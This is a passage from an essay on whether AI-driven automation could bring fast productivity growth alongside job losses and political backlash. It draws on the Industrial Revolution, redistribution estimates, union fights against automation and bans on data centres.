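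The Economist attributes the slow growth to the slow spread of steam. In 1830, all of Britain's steam engines together had about as much power as 1,000 modern cars. It also doubts that machines were the main reason workers struggled. Wages had grown just as slowly in the half-century before, and food prices rose because of war and tariffs on imported grain. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages did better than Allen's figures suggest. Total employment rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860.

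National averages can hide the collapse of a trade. Baron Public Affairs' *Not the AI Revolution You Are Looking For* (2026) cites a handloom weaver, discussed in Parliament in 1835, whose weekly earnings had fallen by 80%. Alexis de Tocqueville, who visited England that year, was astonished that a sixth of the people in such a rich country lived on public charity.

The Economist also points out that riots were less frequent in the early 1800s than later in the century, when wages were growing strongly. The Chartists, who campaigned for working men's right to vote, gained ground only once wages had started to rise in the 1840s. This timing suggests that prosperity can make protest easier to organise. It is compatible with the evidence on threshing machines, which concerns where people rioted in one year rather than how often they rioted over a century.

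The machine-breakers failed to stop mechanization. Parliament made breaking a stocking frame a capital crime in 1812, and few workers could vote. Because displaced workers can now vote, a modern backlash has a much better chance of changing what firms are allowed to do.

In the late 1990s, the internet spread and productivity grew at its fastest rate in decades, but the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, found no wave of public concern about technology and jobs. Unemployment was low and pay was rising for most workers. The institute did find such waves in the early 1980s, the early 2000s, the 2010s and today. Anxiety seems to follow the job market much more closely than technology. The early 2000s are the closest recent match to the argument's prediction that a backlash and fast productivity growth would arrive together. Productivity was growing quickly while hiring was weak,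 and Americans blamed offshoring.

### What would a boom change?

One difference between a backlash during a boom and one in a slump is that there would be more income to share in a boom. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) gives an example in which GDP per person grows by 5% a year instead of 2%. After ten years, the economy is 34% larger than it would otherwise have been. Even if the labour share then fell from 60% to about 45%, workers as a group would still earn as much as they would have without AI. If growth had stayed at 2%, the same fall would cost workers a quarter of their income, and replacing that income would take 15% of GDP.

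The example concerns only the total. Workers who keep their jobs could be earning more while those who lost theirs earn nothing, so some redistribution would still be necessary. If unemployment rose by two percentage points, replacing all the lost pay would cost only about 1.2% of GDP, the same amount employers would have saved on wages.

Dorrell writes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment supply about two-thirds of US government revenue, so if automation reduced employment, revenue would fall just as more people needed help. Governments could tax capital instead, but Dorrell cites International Monetary Fund researchers who modelled a 15% tax on capital income in the UK and found that it would reduce household income by more than twice the amount it raised. CEPR, the think tank that Baker co-founded, is less worried. It argues that if AI sharply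 reduces the demand for labour, governments will no longer have to worry about deficits or an ageing population, because machines will produce what retired people need.

Hall expects voters to be less anxious about a shrinking economy than "furious about being shut out of a booming one". He argues that the New Deal was possible in the 1930s partly because the rich had suffered losses too, whereas in a jobless boom they would be getting richer. Many Americans already expect something like a jobless boom. In the online poll that Berkowitz reports, people who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 points, and those who thought it would not create more jobs outnumbered the rest by 30.

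The political reaction to job losses depends on who loses out as well as how many people do. Baron Public Affairs, a consultancy, argues that revolutions often start among educated young people whose careers fall far short of what they expected. It estimates a shortfall of 321,000 to 421,000 jobs in fields such as design and media between 2022 and 2024, which is less than 0.3% of US employment. The estimate comes from unpublished research that the consultancy commissioned, and it can't show that AI caused the shortfall. But writers, artists and journalists are unusually good at attracting attention, so their complaints could become a national issue long before automating their jobs made any difference to productivity.

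The third change is a stronger temptation to block the technology. If AI adds three percentage points a year to growth, a ban would cost the country a lot of income, but voters who receive none of that income would lose nothing and might keep their jobs. Hall expects them to demand moratoriums on AI in whole sectors, a right for workers to veto automation, and much heavier taxes than AI companies have proposed. He doubts that a settlement those companies wrote in advance would satisfy anyone, since the people affected would have had no part in negotiating it.

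He prefers commitments that take effect automatically, such as compensation that AI companies would owe only if unemployment passed a set level. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), who modelled several combinations of faster growth, job loss and inequality, also favour policies that hold up in different scenarios. An automatic payment would do this, because it would cost nothing if the job losses never came. But it would depend on identifying which job losses AI caused, and Hall says that nobody can yet do this precisely.

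### Can rich countries absorb growth of 5% or 6%?

Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, argues in Project Syndicate's *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (2026) that the benefits of productivity growth as fast as 5% or 6% a year would clearly outweigh the costs. At those rates, output per hour doubles every 12 to 14 years. He accepts that rapid growth can be wrenching, and that faster change makes it harder for laid-off workers to find new jobs. But he argues that today's rich countries have modern safety nets and widespread education, which Britain lacked in the late eighteenth century.

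Some historical evidence suggests that fast productivity growth need not bring a political backlash. The Economist notes that in the mid-twentieth century, US workers sometimes moved between industries and occupations at more than twice today's rate. Many people remember those years for rising wages and calm politics. Baker points to the same era, when productivity grew by roughly 3% a year and most people's living standards rose quickly. Some European countries grew faster still and shared the gains widely.

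But Baker credits the institutions of the time, above all unions, which about a third of private-sector workers belonged to in the 1950s and only about 6% belong to now. The fast-growing European countries were also catching up with American technology, and displaced farm workers there could move into better-paid factory jobs. According to research that The Economist cites, GDP per person in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than about 2.5% a year since 1300, so Strain's claim concerns a speed that no leading economy has experienced.

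The American safety net did poorly in its most direct test, the import shock of the 2000s. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that for each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, yearly wage income fell by about $550 per adult, while government benefits rose by about $58 per person. Strain himself says that many people in the Rust Belt, the old industrial areas of the Midwest and Northeast, would have preferred slower productivity growth. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoğlu and Johnson (2023) argue more broadly that four decades of automation raised productivity and profits in industrial countries without bringing shared prosperity.

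Strain is probably right that rich countries could afford to absorb growth this fast. The evidence that they would is much weaker, because the US fell short after a shock that eliminated less than 2% of its jobs.

### How a backlash could slow growth

If governments don't absorb the shock of automation, voters and unions may try to stop it. Unions have already had some success. Dorrell describes how striking American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries, and won protection against fully automated equipment instead. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in scriptwriting after a strike of nearly five months. Senator Josh Hawley has called for a ban on self-driving cars and trucks.

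Rules like these create legal bottlenecks by requiring a person for tasks that AI could do. In the weak-link example with σ at 0.3, free and unlimited AI for cognitive work raised GDP by 19%. If licensing laws reserved half of that work for people, GDP would rise by only 8%, less than half as much.

Such laws would prevent displacement along with growth. In this example, AI would replace a quarter of workers instead of half. If the displaced workers stayed idle and the change took ten years, output per hour would grow by 3.7% a year instead of 9.1%. A backlash that came early and covered most occupations would leave the country with ordinary growth, but it would not be a case of mass automation without rapid growth, because little would be automated.

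A late backlash could lead to a period of high unemployment without fast productivity growth, but only after a productivity boom. Suppose firms replace a tenth of all workers in three years, and the government then bans new uses of AI. The firms keep the systems they have, so the jobs don't come back. Unemployment would stay high for years while output per hour grew at its usual rate.

Limits on data centres make AI scarce everywhere instead of banning it in particular jobs. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, scarcer capital reduces both GDP and wages, but the model holds the use of AI fixed. In practice, scarce computing power would also become more expensive, so firms would replace fewer people.

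Bughin and van Zeebroeck (2018) warned that AI would bring pain before gains, and that a backlash could block the gains. Restrictions have not done so yet. In a year when hundreds of towns and counties banned or paused data centres, five technology companies still expected to spend more than $700 billion on them in the US, according to Levy. Developers can usually respond to a local ban by building elsewhere, but statewide moratoriums, which a dozen incoming governors support, would be harder to avoid.
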